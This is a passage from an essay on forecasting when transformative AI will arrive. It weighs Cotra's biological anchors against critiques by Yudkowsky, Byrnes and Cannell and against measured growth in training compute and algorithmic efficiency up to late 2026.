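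His second argument is that the computation AI needs depends on how much people know about building it. As researchers learn more, the requirement falls, and the rising supply of hardware will eventually meet it. Forecasters can plot the growth of hardware, but not the growth of knowledge or how much hardware each level of knowledge saves. On this view, brain-based estimates rely on a quantity that is easy to measure but irrelevant to when AI will arrive.

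Yudkowsky also argued that these errors tend to make estimates too high, because a forecaster can only estimate the computation that today's methods need, and people will find more efficient ones. He therefore rejected Cotra's claim that her median was as likely to be too low as too high. As an example of a possible improvement, he mentioned mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word, though he doubted that they would lead anywhere. Many large models now use them, so he was wrong about that technique, but its adoption fits his general argument that somebody would find a more efficient method.

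Yudkowsky's comparison with energy is too strong for estimates of size. A synapse and a parameter do similar jobs, and several of the differences covered in earlier sections, such as precision and recurrence, change the ratio between them by less than a factor of ten. His objection is stronger against estimates of training computation, because a large language model is trained on over a thousand times as many words as a person reads in a lifetime.

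It also weakens Cotra's median more than her upper limits. She estimated about a 90% chance that evolution's total computation or less would be enough, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon total or less would be. If researchers keep finding methods that need less computation, those limits become more likely to hold.

### Much less than the brain, or about as much?

The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that today's methods are a poor guide, but he thinks the brain is a good one. In Byrnes (2021), *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that researchers will one day understand and that is very different from today's networks. If so, Cotra's lifetime anchor is the right one and her adjustments to it are mistakes.

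Byrnes thinks the extra factor of a thousand counts the inefficiency of computers twice, because Carlsmith had already converted neurons into FLOP. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, so a simulated brain already uses 10,000 times as much power as a real one. Multiplying by another thousand would bring the power to 200 megawatts.

Byrnes also expects the true factor to be well below one. For example, some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around a loop. A simulation would have to track perhaps 30 neurons and all their connections, but a programmer who knew what the circuit was for could write one line of code with a sine function. Byrnes thinks training a brain-like system from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

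The double-counting objection holds only if the computer runs the brain's own algorithm. Cotra meant her factor for the networks of 2020 and based it on how much data they needed. Byrnes's reply to her argument about cost is stronger. Cotra thought companies would already have trained such a model if it were so cheap, but they can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes went further in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), guessing that one gaming graphics chip could train a system to human level with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. He also expects that language models will never reach superintelligence at any scale. Nobody has built the algorithm he has in mind, and none of the brain-like learning rules in earlier sections clearly beats backpropagation, so there is no direct evidence for his estimate. He instead cites the human cortex's ability to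 learn farming, science and business with a single design.

Jacob Cannell took the opposite view in 2022. He proposed that the ability of any well-designed brain or network is proportional to the total computation it does while learning. He ranked 17 brains and networks by that total, from a roundworm at 10¹¹ operations, through a honey bee at 10¹⁷ and GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³, to a human at 10²⁵. He thought this order matched their abilities, and he put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at about 75%.

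If Cannell is right, a brain's computation is a good estimate of what a network needs, without a large correction. But his evidence is hard to check. For example, he ranks AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, above a lizard, and it's not obvious how anyone would test that. Total computation also can't be all that matters, because Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same amount of training computation. Cannell limited his rule to systems that are "sufficiently flexible and efficient", which allows for such cases but also makes the rule harder to refute.

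### What happened after 2020

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the assumptions behind Cotra's forecast with measurements collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, following an earlier review by John Crox. The key quantity is effective computation, the number of FLOP in a training run multiplied by how much more each FLOP achieves thanks to better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

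About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. Her growth rate for raw computation, about 2.8 times a year, was much closer to the measured 3.6.

Cotra based her figure on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading image network of 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can't tune their methods directly for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. A growth rate of 3.0 times per year corresponds to halving every seven or eight months, so even the original figure was too slow. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work on the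 most advanced models still had plenty. Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective computation grows at a constant rate from there, it reaches each anchor in the following years.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
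|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Growth this fast can't go on indefinitely, because spending would reach the limits of the economy, so the later dates are the least reliable. Still, the dates in the last column differ by only 12 years, although the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by ten years, almost as much as switching from the smallest anchor to the largest.

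Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The correction moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about much, including that progress would come mainly from computation and that people could measure improvements in algorithms as a multiple of computation. He credits the blogger nostalgebraist with noticing at the time that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, including the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI-safety group Apollo Research, had also criticized Cotra for using single numbers instead of ranges for some of the most important inputs. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

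### Does the flaw remain?

One critic replied that Alexander had not been critical enough of the method. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel. In a chain of five such steps, the typical error is about a factor of five. This cancellation doesn't help if one of the inputs has nothing to do with the answer. The critic's main example was the evolution anchor, which is based almost entirely on worms. The computation in a worm has no obvious bearing on how people evolved to reason, so the critic thought the other numbers produced by the same process couldn't be trusted either.

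Alexander defends the forecast by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon anchor would give almost the same result. This is a good reason to think that the worms did little harm. But it also means that the forecast depends on the anchor Cotra found most plausible, whose horizon she chose largely by judgement.

The same critic questioned whether progress had followed the path Cotra assumed. Until 2023, each major version of GPT used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, and it used far less. Much of the improvement came instead from reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before answering. The critic thinks this is the kind of change Yudkowsky said would upset the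 forecast. Alexander sees it as a small bend in a curve that spans many powers of ten.

Both are partly right. Having models reason for longer moves computation from training to use, and Cotra's anchors covered only training. But developers still train these models by gradient descent with very large amounts of computation, as she expected. Byrnes thinks that approach will eventually fail.

### A requirement that keeps falling

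The growth in algorithmic efficiency creates a problem for every forecast that starts from the brain. If the computation needed for a fixed ability falls threefold each year, then after *t* years it is

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) / 3^*t*

Suppose that 10²⁴ FLOP, the brain's lifetime total, had been exactly enough in 2020 to train a model with some human ability. Training a model with the same ability would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP by 2026 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ by 2032. The brain's total stays the same, so it can equal the requirement in at most one year.

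Cotra knew this, so she estimated the requirement for 2020 and let it fall afterwards. But her forecast then depended mostly on the adjustments. She based the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor on the data that networks needed and on her own judgement, and progress at the measured rate would cancel it in a little over six years. The measurements that made the forecast wrong were also of algorithms, and better neuroscience would not have improved them.

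The threefold rate may not apply to abilities that no model has. Researchers measure it by taking something a model can already do and finding a way to do it with less computation. The first model to achieve something new may need a method that nobody has found, and Byrnes would say this is the case now. The computation required must also stop falling at some point, because a model needs enough parameters to hold what it knows and enough computation to learn it.

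The brain's figure is more useful as an upper limit on that final level. Using Carlsmith's range of speeds, a child's brain develops into an adult's with roughly 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so at least one learning process needs no more than that. The limit applies only to the best possible algorithm, and only if that algorithm can start with whatever evolution built into a newborn. Today's algorithms may need more, and the best one might need far less.

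### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their best models, so most figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculates that training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, somewhat faster than the 3.6-fold growth in Alexander's comparison. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, but labels that figure speculative.

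According to a December forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has since stated that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions.

These runs used 100 to 500 times the lifetime computation of a brain. Cotra's anchors are measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the runs must be converted to the same unit. At a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency per year, six years multiply 10²⁶ FLOP by 729, and five years multiply Grok 4's total by 243. Both come to about 10²⁹ FLOP, which is ten times the lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the short-horizon one.

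The gap is larger for parameters. Cotra estimated 300 trillion, about a hundred times as many as Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models.

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that models were close to completing software tasks that take a person a day, and they have since passed that point. In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, as an example of how long a solution can stay hidden despite a million-dollar prize. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. So a network can do some of the hardest intellectual work with much less computation than most of the anchors imply, and probably with far fewer parameters than Cotra expected.

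By Cotra's standard, nobody has yet trained a transformative model, because the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year. As an example of what language models couldn't do, Byrnes gave founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He believes developers are using more and more computation to make up for a missing algorithm.

The results count somewhat against the lifetime anchor, because training compute has passed its median and the predicted effect hasn't followed. They also count against a simple reading of Cannell's rule. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, five times Cannell's figure for a human brain, yet it was well short of human ability in most kinds of work. Cannell had said that new algorithms might also be needed, so his forecast of 2026 to 2032 is still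 open.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed too, because models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds but are not yet equal to people overall. This conclusion seems premature. Cotra's horizon describes how soon a model gets feedback in training, not how long its tasks last, and the short-horizon hypothesis was that skills learned from quick feedback would carry over to longer work. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word now complete tasks lasting a day, which fits that hypothesis fairly well. Training also still uses a hundred times less compute than the anchor specifies, so the test is probably a year or two away.

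### Would a near hit confirm the argument?

If a company trained a transformative model in 2028 using 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, it would match the short-horizon anchor exactly, but such a match could easily happen by chance. The medians of Cotra's six anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. If a match means falling within a factor of ten of a median, they cover 11 of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10⁴². A number picked at random from that range, with each order of magnitude equally likely, would match at least one anchor 73% of the time.

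Predicting the right date is easier still, because when effective computation grows 10.7 times a year, an estimate of the requirement that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about three years. Moravec likewise argued that a large error in his estimate of the brain's speed would shift his forecast by only about a decade. If AI matches people by the early 2030s, the medium-horizon anchor will look accurate whether or not the brain is a good guide to how much computation AI needs.

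An accurate forecast would be stronger evidence against the belief, in 2020, that no feasible amount of computation would be enough. Cotra gave that view little weight, and she was right that ordinary training methods would keep improving as they scaled. That supports scaling more than it supports using the brain to estimate how much scale is needed.

A better test would apply the same conversion to brains of several sizes. Cotra noted that her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She saw nothing that obviously contradicted this, but the comparison is hard to judge because GPT-3 could write essays and had no body. It would be easier to compare an ability that animals and networks share, such as recognising objects. If the ratio of the network's computation to the brain's were roughly the same for a bee, a mouse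 and a monkey, there would be a reason to extend it to people. The ratio would still apply only to networks of a particular date, because later ones would match the monkey with less computation.
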